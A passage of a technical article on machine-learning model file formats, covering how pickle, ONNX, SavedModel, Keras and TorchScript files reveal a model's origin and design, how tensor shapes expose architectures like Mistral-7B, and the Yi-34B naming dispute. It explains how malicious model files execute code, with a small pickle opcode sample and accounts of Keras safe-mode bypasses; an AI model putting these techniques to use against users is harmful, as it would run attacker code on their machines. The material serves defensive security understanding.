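With a state dictionary, the loading program builds the network from its own code and then fills in the numbers. PyTorch can also save the whole model as one object. This takes less code, but PyTorch's tutorial on saving models warns that pickle saves only a path to the model's class, not the class itself, so the loader must find the class at that path.

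A pickle file of the whole thirteen-weight network in PyTorch's guide would name the network's class, `MyModule`, and the class of its two layers, PyTorch's `Linear`. It would not include the source code of `MyModule`, which contains the step that applies ReLU between the layers.

In *Pickle's nine flaws*, Batchelder lists "Appears to pickle code" as a flaw. Python's developers deliberately left the code for an object's class out of the pickle file. According to Kerr and Warsaw, this lets a programmer fix a bug in a class, or add methods to it, and still load objects saved before the change. However, loading depends on the module and class keeping the same names and locations.

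Posts on the forum of fast.ai, which makes a library built on PyTorch, show two ways this goes wrong. In *Lesson 2 Hugging Face spaces giving Fasttransform error*, a user tried to load a model on a Hugging Face server, but Python couldn't find a module that the file referred to and gave the error "No module named 'fasttransform'". Exporting the model again from two other computers didn't help, and neither did retraining it. In *Load_learner*, Python found the module, which is part of the text-processing library spaCy, but the module had nothing named `cluster`, which the file needed.

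PyTorch's older format, used before the zip archive, included the source text of a saved model's classes and the path of the file it came from. The loader compared this text with the installed code but never ran it, and PyTorch 1.12 still defines a `SourceChangeWarning` for any differences. In an old whole-model file, the text can be the best available record of the model's design, and the path may contain the developer's user name.

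Flair's files fall between a state dictionary and a whole model. The ner-english-fast file holds some parts of the tagger as complete objects, including the word representations and their layers. But `SequenceTagger`, the class of object that Flair's loading function returns, isn't among the file's 21 references, so the file doesn't hold the tagger as a single object. Loading the file requires compatible versions of flair, gensim and NumPy as well as PyTorch.

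The flair team later saved ner-english again for version 0.14.0 of the library, with the note "remove gensim". Hugging Face's *flair/ner-english* lists six references in the new file, compared with 19 in the early upload, and the size fell from 432 to 419 megabytes. The new file depends on less outside code and should be easier to load in future. It is also less informative, because its references no longer include the LSTM layers or the word vectors, so a reader would have to work those out from the tensors or other text in the file.

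### Why loading a pickle is dangerous

`GLOBAL` and `REDUCE` work with any callable that Python can import, whether or not it has anything to do with models. Whoever writes the file chooses the callable and its arguments. A programmer could define a class whose `__reduce__` method returns Python's `print` function and the word "hello". Saving an object of that class would produce these instructions, again without the writes to the memo:

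```
'builtins'  'print'   put two names on the stack
STACK_GLOBAL          import print
'hello'               put its argument on the stack
TUPLE1                wrap the argument
REDUCE                call print with "hello"
STOP
```

Loading the file displays "hello" on the screen. The loader then returns `None`, Python's empty value, because that is what `print` returns. Python's documentation has a similar example that calls a function for running system commands instead of `print`. The command in that example only displays "hello world", but the file could just as easily contain one that deletes the user's files.

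An attacker's file can also return a working model. Hugging Face took a pickle containing one sentence and added instructions at the front that print a message. Loading it printed the message and then returned the sentence intact. A user who loaded a model altered this way could test it, get good answers and notice nothing. The test would come too late anyway, because the added instructions run before the program uses any weights.

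A pickle can run any code even though it doesn't store functions, because it can hold program text as a string and have Python pass it to a built-in function, such as `exec`, that runs it. Importing a module can also cause harm by itself, since Python runs the module's top-level code the first time it imports it, but the module must already be on the computer.

Code that runs this way has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file. It can usually read the user's documents and passwords and connect to the internet. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a less obvious attack, in which the code changes some of the model's weights in memory after the loader has rebuilt them. The tensors in the file stay the same, so comparing them with a clean copy wouldn't reveal the change.

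Python's developers knew about this problem long before people shared models as pickles. Up to version 2.2, the loader called only functions that somebody had marked as safe. The developers removed these checks in version 2.3, released in 2003. According to the comments in `pickletools`, nobody had analysed pickle's security well enough to guarantee that untrusted files were safe, and no use of pickle justified the effort.

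The documentation for Python 3.1 warned programmers never to load pickles from an untrusted or unauthenticated source. The current documentation says more bluntly that pickle "is not secure" and that a malicious file can execute arbitrary code during loading.

### Reading a pickle without running it

Because the pickle machine has no loops or conditions, a program can list every instruction in a file without running them. `pickletools` does this, and Hugging Face uses it to produce the lists of references on its website. Python's `pickle` module can also display a file's contents from the command line, but it loads the file to do so. Kerr and Warsaw recommend `pickletools` for files from an untrusted source.

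A list of references can still leave doubt about what a file does. The list for ner-english-fast includes `builtins.getattr`, which fetches any part of an object by name. Python writes this reference when it saves an object's method, so a harmless file can contain it. But an attacker can also use it to reach a function that isn't in the list.

Hugging Face marked the ner-english-fast file as unsafe. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless only after reviewing its operations by hand and comparing them with flair's source code. The model had more than a million downloads, and few of its users are likely to have done the same.

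### Other files that use pickle

A file can contain a pickle even if its name doesn't suggest it. Joblib is a common format for models from scikit-learn, a library for methods such as decision trees and linear regression. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes joblib as an extension of pickle that handles large NumPy arrays efficiently. Dill, another extension, can save functions that plain pickle can't, including lambdas, which are short unnamed functions in Python. Joblib and dill files can run code when loaded, just as pickle files can.

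An ordinary `.npy` file, NumPy's own format, holds a short text header and raw numbers. It contains a pickle only if the array's elements are Python objects, so Casey and colleagues are too broad in also classing the format as unsafe. Since version 1.16.3, released in 2019, NumPy has loaded arrays of Python objects only if the user sets the `allow_pickle` option. Setting it for an untrusted file carries the same risk as loading any other pickle.

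## Formats that store the computation as well as the weights

A safetensors or pickle file of the thirteen-weight network leaves out the ReLU step, but an ONNX, SavedModel, Keras or TorchScript file would include it. These four formats therefore show more of a model's design than tensors alone. They also give the loading program more to carry out, which causes most of their security flaws.

### The ONNX model record

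An ONNX file is one large record in Protocol Buffers, a compact binary notation for structured data. A tool called `protoc` can print the record as text, and the viewer Netron draws it as a diagram. Neither tool runs the model. The ONNX specification defines the top-level fields, and these bear most on a model's origin:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `ir_version` | The version of the file structure |
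| `opset_import` | The sets of operators that the model uses, each with a version |
| `producer_name`, `producer_version` | The tool that generated the file |
| `domain` | A namespace based on the responsible organisation's web domain |
| `doc_string` | A free-text description |
| `metadata_props` | Pairs of text strings, with standard names for the author and licence |
| `graph` | The operations and the weights |

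An example in the ONNX documentation prints these fields for an existing file. The producer is OnnxMLTools version 1.2.0.0116, the structure version is 3, and there are no metadata pairs. OnnxMLTools converts models from other libraries, so the producer field identifies the converter rather than the library that trained the model. PyTorch's own exporter sets the producer name to `pytorch`.

The operator set version helps date a file. According to ONNX's *API Reference*, release 1.23.0 of the ONNX library comes with operator set 28, so a file that needs set 28 can't be older than that set. A low version number is weaker evidence of a file's age, because people often export to an older set so that older software can run the model.

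### What PyTorch writes into each node

The graph is a list of nodes, and each node applies one operator, such as addition, to named inputs. A node always comes after the nodes whose results it uses. The graph also stores the weights, as named tensors called initializers.

PyTorch's current exporter also copies parts of the author's program into the nodes. PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025) documents the metadata that it attaches, using a small model that adds two inputs. The metadata values below come from that guide, and the first four lines follow from the operation they describe:

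```
op_type: Add               the operator
domain: (empty)            it belongs to ONNX's standard set
input: x, y                the values to add
output: add                a name for the result
metadata_props:
  namespace                the model's class, then PyTorch's operation
    __main__.SimpleAddModel/add: aten.add.Tensor
  pkg.torch.onnx.class_hierarchy
    ['__main__.SimpleAddModel', 'aten.add.Tensor']
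  pkg.torch.onnx.name_scopes
    ['', 'add']
  pkg.torch.onnx.stack_trace
    File "simpleadd.py", line 7, in forward
        return torch.add(x, y)
```

A program needs only the first four lines to run the node, and the rest are for debugging. The last entry gives the author's source file, the line number and the text of the line. In a larger model, the class hierarchy would list every module that contains the operation, so a reader could recover much of the original program's structure.

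PyTorch includes the stack trace whenever one is available, and this exporter has been the default since version 2.9. Someone who exports a model with the standard settings may therefore publish fragments of private source code without noticing. The guide's example shows only a file name, but Python often records the full path, which can contain a user name or the name of an internal project.

Other metadata records which tensors are learned parameters and which are buffers, such as the running mean of a normalisation layer. If the exporter renames a tensor, it keeps the original name, for example `fc1.weight`, in a separate field.

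ONNX has allowed metadata on individual nodes only since version 10 of the file structure. Node names in older files can still reveal the module structure, because PyTorch's previous exporter wrote names such as `/fc0/Gemm`, where `fc0` is what the model's author called the layer and `Gemm` is the operator.

Converters differ in how much metadata they write. jax2onnx, which exports models from Google's JAX library, adds source locations only if the user turns them on. The ONNX project also has a tool that deletes metadata and descriptions from graphs, nodes and functions. A comment in its source code leaves open whether the tool should also clean the model record's own fields. So a file with no stack traces may have come from another converter or an older exporter, or somebody may have removed its metadata.

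### Custom operators and external data in ONNX

The ONNX specification describes a graph as a computation without side effects, meaning it produces outputs and changes nothing else. A developer can add custom operators, but the file contains only their names and the name of their operator set. The code for these operators must be in the program that runs the model or in a library that the user installs, and a program that lacks an operator must reject the model. An uploader may supply such a library with the model, which is dangerous because installing it means running the uploader's code.

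An ONNX file can't exceed 2 GB, so larger models keep their weights in a separate data file. For each tensor stored this way, the model file gives the data file's name and optionally a position, a length and a SHA-1 hash. The model file's own hash doesn't cover these weights, so it would still match if somebody replaced the data file.

The data file's name has also caused security flaws. GitHub's *ONNX* (2026), an advisory published in April, describes CVE-2026-34447 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws). The ONNX library is supposed to read data files only from the model's own folder, so it rejected absolute paths and paths that lead up to a parent folder. It then checked that the name belonged to an ordinary file, but that check followed symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file elsewhere. An attacker could put such a link in an archive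 with a model, and the library would read the linked file into a tensor.

The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity. It exposes the contents of a file but doesn't run code, and the attacker still has to get the tensor back. That could happen on a service that converts uploaded models and returns the results.

CVE's *ONNX* (2026) describes a related flaw in which the library checked for symbolic links but missed hard links, which look like regular files. Saving a model was also vulnerable. According to CISA's *ONNX symlink-following and path-traversal arbitrary file write* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, someone who could write to the folder where a victim saved a model could plant a link there that made the library add data to another of the victim's files. Version 1.21.0 fixed all three flaws.

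In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) classed ONNX as secure because they knew of no way to inject code through it. These advisories don't contradict that classification, because it covers only code injection and they describe other kinds of harm.

### TensorFlow SavedModel

A SavedModel is a folder whose main file, `saved_model.pb`, holds the graph, again in Protocol Buffers. A subfolder named `variables` holds the weights. The graph comes with signatures, named entry points that list the name, number type and shape of each input and output. Signatures often show what a model is for. For instance, one that takes colour images and returns 1,000 scores suggests an image classifier.

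The main file also records the TensorFlow version that saved the model and tags such as `serve`, which marks a graph meant for making predictions. TensorFlow saves the source file and line behind each operation only if the developer asks for it, and it puts them in a separate debug file. A typical SavedModel therefore reveals less about the author's computer than an ONNX file from PyTorch's current exporter.

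TensorFlow graphs can have side effects, which the ONNX specification doesn't allow. TensorFlow's standard operators include some that read and write files. An attacker could add one to a working model, and it would run with the rest of the graph, usually when somebody uses the model. A SavedModel can also specify an initialisation step that runs as soon as the model loads.

TensorFlow's developers don't regard this as a flaw. Their security policy, quoted in CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), describes models as "practically programs that TensorFlow executes" and equates using an untrusted model with running untrusted code. Zhao and colleagues rate SavedModel as only partly vulnerable because custom operators need explicit loading. They don't account for the built-in file operators, which need no extra library. An attacker who can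 write a file to the right place, such as a folder of startup scripts, can often get code to run later.

### What a Keras file contains

Keras has an older format based on HDF5 (`.h5`) and a newer one (`.keras`). Both store a JSON list of the model's layers and their settings, along with the Keras version. If the developer had set the model up for training, the file usually also includes the training method and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

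A `.keras` file is a zip archive with three main parts. `config.json` describes the layers, `model.weights.h5` holds the weights, and `metadata.json` gives the Keras version and the date and time of saving. The time comes from the clock of the computer that saved the file and is recorded without a time zone. It changes whenever somebody loads the model and saves it again, so it shows the age of the file, not the weights.

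Keras numbers unnamed layers in the order the program creates them, so if a small model's first layer is called `dense_12`, the author had probably already built other models in the same session.

Keras files can also contain Python code. A Lambda layer applies a function that the developer wrote, often a single line that rescales the input. If the function is an unnamed lambda, Keras stores its bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python runs. According to the security company Corgea, Keras restores the function by decoding the stored text into bytes, passing them to Python's `marshal` module, and wrapping the result in a new function. This lets the developer's function work as before, but it also lets any code that somebody has substituted for it run.

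The bytecode also normally includes the path of the author's source file. Its format depends on the Python version, so a Lambda layer saved under one version may fail to load under another.

### Why safe mode has not made Keras files safe

Keras 2.13 introduced a safe mode that refuses to load stored lambda functions. It is on by default, but users can turn it off for files they trust. In April 2024, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, published CVE-2024-3660 to warn users of earlier versions.

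Google objected that this was not a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already covered the risk. CERT/CC published the advisory anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade. It argued that many newcomers download models from public hubs without knowing that a model can contain code, and expect a trusted library to run only its own code. CERT/CC has the better argument, since a warning in TensorFlow's security policy does little to protect someone who has never read it.

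Safe mode only checked for layers marked as lambda functions, and raised an error if it found one. But `config.json` can also refer to functions by name, much as a pickle file does. According to GitHub's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), an attacker could edit the configuration to name any Python function and its arguments, and Keras would run it during loading. This vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, bypassed safe mode because the file contained no bytecode.

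Keras responded by allowing all functions from four of its own packages and no others, though only some of them were safe to call from an untrusted file. GitHub's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) explains a way round this found by Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog. The approved packages included a function that downloads files, which a model could use to overwrite files on the user's computer.

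Safe mode also had no effect on `.h5` files. CERT/CC had pointed this out in 2024, and Keras's documentation limited the option to the newer format. But GitHub's *The Keras Model.load_model method silently ignores safe_mode=True* (2025) reports that Keras gave no warning when a user opened an `.h5` file with safe mode on. The person who reported the problem asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they expected to happen, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

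Some Keras layers load a second model in another format, which opened further gaps in safe mode. One layer wraps a PyTorch model stored as a pickle, and PyPA's *Keras framework vulnerable to deserialization of untrusted data* (2026) reports that this layer could run code even with safe mode on. (PyPA, the Python Packaging Authority, maintains a database of flaws in Python packages.) Another layer wraps a SavedModel. CVE's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) describes how a `.keras` file could use that layer to load an attacker's SavedModel, whose operations ran when the user made a prediction.

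In July 2026, researchers disclosed a mistake in the check for Lambda layers. Safe mode can be on, off or unset, and PyPA's *Keras* (2026) reports that the check treated "unset" as "off". This affected programs that copied a model or rebuilt a single layer without first turning safe mode on. Corgea limits the flaw to versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1, but PyPA lists all earlier versions as well. PyPA's range is more plausible because PyPA also lists a fixed release, 3.12.3, in an older series.

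The PyTorch wrapper had a similar problem in the same month. GitHub's *Keras* (2026) lists version 3.15.0 as vulnerable in its description but as the fix in its version list.

| Published | Flaw | How the check failed | Affected Keras versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | CVE-2024-3660 | There was no check | Before 2.13 |
| March 2025 | CVE-2025-1550 | It covered stored code but not named functions | Before 3.9 |
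| August 2025 | Bypass of the previous fix | It approved whole packages | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-9905 | The loader skipped it for `.h5` files | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 |
| 2025 | CVE-2025-49655 | It missed a pickle inside a layer | 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 |
| April 2026 | CVE-2026-1462 | It missed a SavedModel that a layer loaded | 3.13.0 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-12481 | It treated "unset" as "off" | Up to 3.12.2, and 3.13.0 to 3.14.1 |
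| July 2026 | CVE-2026-12484 | It did not apply when the setting was unset | Up to 3.12.2, and 3.13.0 to 3.14.1; 3.15.0 unclear |

Most of these flaws exist because safe mode began as a block on one dangerous feature, while the configuration could already refer to many functions and layers that nobody had reviewed for how a hostile file might use them. Users should leave safe mode on because it stops the simplest attack, but they should still load untrusted Keras files only in an isolated environment with no passwords or private data.

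### TorchScript

A TorchScript file is a zip archive, like an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint, but it has an extra folder named `code` that contains the model's operations as text in a restricted form of Python. Anyone who unpacks the archive can read this text. PyTorch generates it from the author's program, so comments disappear and many variables get new names, but class names and the order of the operations usually survive.

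Each code file usually has a debug record next to it, with the extension `.debug_pkl`, that links the generated code to the original source. The record can contain file paths, line numbers and parts of the source text. Developers who check the readable code before publishing a model can easily miss these records because they are binary files.

TorchScript code runs in PyTorch's own interpreter, which can't call arbitrary Python functions. However, some of the code can run during loading, when an object restores its saved state, and the available operations include ones that read and write files. This fits the classification by Kellas and colleagues.

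### How well a stored graph identifies the design

The four tensors of the thirteen-weight network could belong to a design with ReLU between the two layers, another function there, or none. In an ONNX file, a node with the operator `Relu` between the layers shows that the network uses ReLU. This is stronger evidence than a tensor name because the program runs the node. An uploader can rename a tensor and adjust the loading code without affecting the output, but removing the ReLU node would change the results.

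These formats record a model's design at different levels of detail. A Keras configuration names the layers the developer chose, such as an LSTM with 64 units. An ONNX graph or a SavedModel may break the same layer into many small operations. TorchScript can preserve conditions and loops from the developer's program, but PyTorch's current ONNX exporter removes nearly all Python control flow and fixes the value of any input that isn't a tensor. If the program had two modes, the exported graph may show only the one in use during export.

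Exporters also rewrite graphs to make them faster. Since version 2.7, PyTorch's ONNX exporter has by default calculated constant parts of the graph in advance and removed redundant steps. Many converters merge a normalisation layer into the layer before it, which changes that layer's weights and leaves no separate running mean or variance in the file. Even without optimisation, the same PyTorch layer can become a single `Gemm` node or a multiplication followed by an addition, depending on the shape of its input.

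Two files can hold the same model but have different graphs. If two large graphs match node for node, they almost certainly come from the same design, but a mismatch may only mean that the files went through different tools. A match also doesn't show whether one model descends from the other, because two teams can train the same published architecture from scratch and export graphs that differ only in their weights.

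## Working out a model's design from tensor names and shapes

A safetensors file has no computation graph, but someone who knows the common designs can work out most of a model's structure from the header. The tensor names usually indicate what each tensor does, and the shapes give the size of each part. Mistral-7B-v0.1 has a regular enough structure to work through in full.

### The tensors of Mistral-7B

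finbarrtimbers, in *Mistral weights, with shapes*, lists all 291 of the model's tensors, leaving out the `model.` prefix that most names have in the published files. The layer numbers run from 0 to 31, so the model has 32 layers. Each layer has the same nine tensors.

| Tensor | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| `embed_tokens.weight` | [32000, 4096] | 131,072,000 |
| **In each layer:** | | |
| `self_attn.q_proj.weight` | [4096, 4096] | 16,777,216 |
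| `self_attn.k_proj.weight` | [1024, 4096] | 4,194,304 |
| `self_attn.v_proj.weight` | [1024, 4096] | 4,194,304 |
| `self_attn.o_proj.weight` | [4096, 4096] | 16,777,216 |
| `mlp.gate_proj.weight` | [14336, 4096] | 58,720,256 |
| `mlp.up_proj.weight` | [14336, 4096] | 58,720,256 |
| `mlp.down_proj.weight` | [4096, 14336] | 58,720,256 |
| `input_layernorm.weight` | [4096] | 4,096 |
| `post_attention_layernorm.weight` | [4096] | 4,096 |
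| **After the last layer:** | | |
| `norm.weight` | [4096] | 4,096 |
| `lm_head.weight` | [32000, 4096] | 131,072,000 |

The embedding has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the model has 32,000 tokens and represents each as 4,096 numbers. At the output, `lm_head` turns 4,096 numbers into a score for every token that could come next. Some models reuse the embedding for this step and have no `lm_head` tensor.

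The `self_attn` tensors belong to attention, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each value to use. PyTorch normally stores a matrix with one row per output, so the row counts show that Mistral's queries have 4,096 numbers while its keys and values have 1,024. Four query heads therefore share each key head and value head. This design, called grouped-query attention, saves memory on long texts.

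A loader that isn't set up for the smaller key matrix will reject the model. Laurab, in *Unable to load model in latest llama.cpp build*, posted the error from an older-format copy of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The program required a key tensor of 8,192 by 8,192, but the file's was 8,192 by 1,024. Adding the option `-gqa 8` solved the problem, where 8 is 8,192 divided by 1,024.

The `mlp` tensors form the feed-forward part, which widens each token's 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and then narrows them back to 4,096. It has two widening matrices because the design is gated, which means the model passes the output of `gate_proj` through a function and multiplies the result by the output of `up_proj`.

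Adding up one layer gives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{attention} &= 2 \times 4096^2 + 2 \times 1024 \times 4096 = 41{,}943{,}040\\
\text{feed-forward} &= 3 \times 14336 \times 4096 = 176{,}160{,}768\\
\text{normalisation} &= 2 \times 4096 = 8{,}192\\
\text{one layer} &= 218{,}112{,}000
\end{aligned}
$$

The whole model then has

$$32 \times 218{,}112{,}000 + 2 \times 131{,}072{,}000 + 4{,}096 = 7{,}241{,}732{,}096$$

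weights. Hugging Face's record for Mistral AI's *mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1* has exactly this number, all in the 16-bit type BF16. The index in hwanhe's *Mistral_test01*, a user's copy of a Mistral 7B model, gives a total size of 14,483,464,192 bytes, which is two bytes per weight.

The calculation also shows how many weights are in the checkpoint from Hugging Face's loading guide. The checkpoint's total size is 28,966,928,384 bytes, which is exactly four bytes for each of the 7,241,732,096 weights in a model with Mistral's shapes.

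### What the shapes leave open

The shapes don't determine the number of attention heads. The 4,096 query numbers could belong to 32 heads of 128 numbers, 64 heads of 64, or 16 heads of 256, and the tensors would have the same shapes in each case. Mistral's `config.json` sets 32 query heads and 8 key heads. A reader could guess these counts because 128 is a common head size, but couldn't confirm them from the header alone. Some newer designs normalise each head separately, which adds a tensor whose shape gives the head size.

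Other settings have no tensor. One is the activation, the function the gate uses, which is SiLU in Mistral. Another is the normalisation constant, a tiny number (0.00001 here) that prevents division by zero. A third is the attention window, which limits how many tokens back each layer can attend.

Mistral has no tensor for word order either, because it uses rotary position encoding. The model rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For position $p$ and pair $i$, with heads of 128 numbers, the angle in radians is

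$$p \times b^{-2i/128}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 63$$

where $b$ is a fixed number called the base. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full turn. With a base of 1,000,000, it takes about 5.1 million. A program that used the wrong base would still load every tensor without an error, but the model would misjudge the distances between words.

### Two versions with the same shapes

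Mistral AI changed these kinds of settings between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the model. *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, the model card for the chat version of 0.2, lists a longer context (32,000 tokens instead of 8,000), a new rotary base and the removal of the attention window. None of these changes affects a tensor's shape. An unofficial group converted the 0.2 base model for Hugging Face, and Mistral Community gives its size as 7.24 billion weights, the same as version 0.1.

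The configuration files show two of the three changes:

| Setting | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, width, feed-forward width | 32; 4,096; 14,336 | The same |
| Query heads, key heads | 32; 8 | The same |
| Activation, normalisation constant | SiLU; 0.00001 | The same |
| Rotary base | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attention window | 4,096 tokens | None |
| Maximum positions | 32,768 | 32,768 |

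The longer context doesn't appear as a change, because the file for version 0.1 already allowed 32,768 positions. xcjthu pointed out in *What is the maximum length of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2?* that this conflicts with Mistral's report, which describes training with a context length of 8,000 tokens. The field sets the maximum length the software allows, so it is weak evidence of the lengths used in training.

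The model card isn't consistent either. It first describes the chat model as a fine-tuned version of 0.2, but further down gives 0.1 as the basis and lists the attention window among the model's features. The later text is probably left over from the older card.

Copied settings can spread in the same way. The unofficial conversion of version 0.2 at first had an attention window by mistake. DrNicefellow reported this in March 2024 in *Sliding window should be null in config.json*, and the group corrected it the next day. In *Set sliding window to null to match Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*, veden later proposed the same correction for a fine-tuned model and suggested that its developer might have started from an early copy of the conversion. An inherited mistake like this can be a better clue to a file's history than a correct value, which many unrelated models may share. But it is only a clue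 to where the settings came from, because someone can copy a settings file without the weights.

### Names as marks of a code family

Developers could give tensors any names, but most build on existing code and keep its names, so the names usually identify the code family:

| Role | Llama style on Hugging Face | GPT-2 style | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `model.embed_tokens.weight` | `wte.weight` | `token_embd.weight` |
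| Normalisation before attention | `model.layers.0.input_layernorm.weight` | `h.0.ln_1.weight` | `blk.0.attn_norm.weight` |
| Query projection | `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` | Part of `h.0.attn.c_attn.weight` | `blk.0.attn_q.weight` |
| Final normalisation | `model.norm.weight` | `ln_f.weight` | `output_norm.weight` |

Llama-style tensor names are now so common that they are weak evidence of who trained a model. *realizar 0.8.5*, a software package that recognises tensors from many model families, lists `model.embed_tokens.weight` for both Google's Gemma and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It treats any architecture it doesn't recognise as Llama.

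Mistral's tensor names also follow the Llama style, and one community conversion, kittn's *mistral-7B-v0.1-hf*, is tagged `llama` instead of `mistral` on Hugging Face. The tag refers to the code that runs the model and doesn't mean that Mistral AI started from Meta's weights.

Names can also show which release a copy came from. The attention key tensor in Laurab's error message has Meta's own name, `layers.0.attention.wk.weight`. Mistral AI's direct download also names its layers differently from the Hugging Face version, so minghuaw converted it separately in *Mistral 7B v0.1 model for mlx-rs*. Two files with no names in common can therefore hold the same weights.

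### Fused, additional and missing tensors

Some designs combine several matrices in one tensor. GPT-2's `c_attn` holds the query, key and value projections side by side. Ollama, a program for running models locally, lists a model with the architecture prefix `qwen35moe` whose `attn_qkv` tensor has 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs. The shape doesn't show how those outputs are divided among queries, keys and values, so a combined tensor reveals less about the design than three separate ones would.

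An additional tensor often narrows down a model's design more than dozens of familiar ones do. *Delete folder huggingface with huggingface_hub*, a record of deleted files on Hugging Face, includes an index with Llama-style names and a `k_proj.bias` tensor. This tensor is an attention bias, a list of numbers that a layer adds to its output. Mistral and standard Llama models don't have it, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models do.

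A third dimension usually indicates a mixture of experts, a design with several alternative feed-forward parts in each layer. Ollama's listing for Mixtral 8x7B, another Mistral AI model, has a `ffn_gate_exps` tensor of shape [4096, 14336, 8], so there are eight experts. A small tensor of shape [4096, 8] is used to score them for each token. The model uses two experts per token, but that number is only in the metadata.

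The attention matrices and the individual experts have the same dimensions as the corresponding parts of Mistral-7B. One layer of Mixtral therefore has

$$41{,}943{,}040 + 8 \times 176{,}160{,}768 + 4096 \times 8 + 8{,}192 = 1{,}451{,}270{,}144$$

weights, and the whole model has 46.7 billion. That is well below the 56 billion that "8x7B" suggests, because the experts share the attention matrices and the embedding. The matching dimensions don't show whether Mistral AI made the experts from Mistral-7B's weights or trained them from scratch.

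A file may also contain only an adapter, a small set of weights that modifies an existing model. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and $s$ is a scaling factor. The shapes reveal the rank $r$ and the width of the parent model, but the scaling factor comes from a settings file. dfurman's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* includes an adapter of 109 MB, less than one percent of the full model's size. A rank of 32 on all four attention projections, with four bytes per number, would take 109 MB. So would a rank of 64 with two bytes per number, and a reader would need the header to tell them apart.

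Many developers add the product $BA$ to the parent's weights before publishing. The published model then has no separate adapter tensors, and its tensors have the same names and shapes as the parent's.

### What converters rename and reorder

A GGUF converter replaces Hugging Face's tensor names with shorter ones. *boostr 0.2.0*, a package that loads GGUF files, maps them back, for example from `blk.0.attn_q.weight` to `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight`. For Mixtral, the architecture field is `llama`, so the new names and this field together obscure some of the difference between Mixtral and Llama. The metadata still lists Mixtral 8x7B v0.1 as the parent model.

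GGUF also lists dimensions in the opposite order from Hugging Face. An embedding with shape [32000, 4096] on Hugging Face is listed as [4096, 32000] in GGUF, although the weights can be stored in the same order.

Bin Adil and Aamir found that the converter also reorders the rows of the query and key matrices for Llama-family models. The header doesn't show this change because the shapes stay the same. Rotary encoding works on pairs of numbers, and the converter moves the rows to suit llama.cpp. Meta's original code pairs neighbouring numbers, while Hugging Face's code pairs each number in the first half of a head with one in the second half. Anyone who compared the original and converted files number by number without undoing the change could wrongly conclude that the weights were different.

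### The Yi-34B dispute

In November 2023, two tensor names caused an international argument about the origin of Yi-34B, a language model with 34 billion weights. The Chinese company 01.AI, founded by the AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee, had released the model. A developer named ehartford wrote on its Hugging Face page that it used exactly Llama's architecture except for two renamed tensors. Llama's `input_layernorm` had become `ln1`, and `post_attention_layernorm` had become `ln2`.

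ehartford praised the model and asked for the standard names so that existing Llama software would work with it. Another user checked the code and found no other change to the architecture, but noted a new tokenizer with twice as many tokens.

Richard Lin, the Yi team's open source director, agreed to restore the names. He said the team had renamed parts of the code for training experiments and forgotten to change them back before the release. He apologised for the confusion and promised a review of the rest of the code.

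The explanation is plausible, because renaming two of the nine tensors in each layer would have done little to hide the design. The other seven kept their Llama names, and the code was public. The developer chargoddard soon published *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy with the standard names whose weights load with ordinary Llama code.

A user called JosephusCheung then argued that Meta's Llama 2 licence covers code as well as weights and forbids using either to improve other language models. On this reading, a Yi model in Llama format would be a derivative of Llama, and 01.AI would have to accept Meta's terms, including the requirement to get permission above 700 million monthly users. ehartford replied that the licence applies to Meta's trained weights, not to a published architecture.

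A developer of Hugging Face's Transformers library replied that the library's Llama code is not under Meta's licence, and that the developers had made sure of this when they added the model. That removes the main premise of JosephusCheung's argument, because people can run a Llama-format model without Meta's code. The reply doesn't settle what the licence requires of someone who does use Meta's code.

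TechNode had already reported 01.AI's statement to Chinese outlets that Yi drew on the industry's leading public results and used the proven structure of GPT. On 21 February 2024, the New York Times wrote that 01.AI had "built on Meta's technology", training the system with new data to make it more powerful. That wording suggests that the company started from Llama's weights.

EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. It said that tensor names matter for compatibility and that its own early releases had caused similar problems. It also traced the main features of Llama 2's design to earlier publications by other groups. Google researchers introduced the gated feed-forward function in 2020 and grouped-query attention in 2023, and the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced rotary encoding in 2021. 01.AI could have used all three without Llama. The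 training data and training system were the costly parts of the work, and Meta had published neither.

EleutherAI's argument shows that the names didn't support the newspaper's claim, but it relies on 01.AI's own account of how it trained the model. The shapes are more direct evidence. Yi-34B represents each token with 7,168 numbers, whereas the Llama 2 models that Meta released use 4,096, 5,120 or 8,192. To start from any of them, 01.AI would have had to resize every matrix. The company therefore can't have simply loaded Llama 2 and continued training, although the shapes don't rule out a less direct descent.

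### Shared design and shared weights

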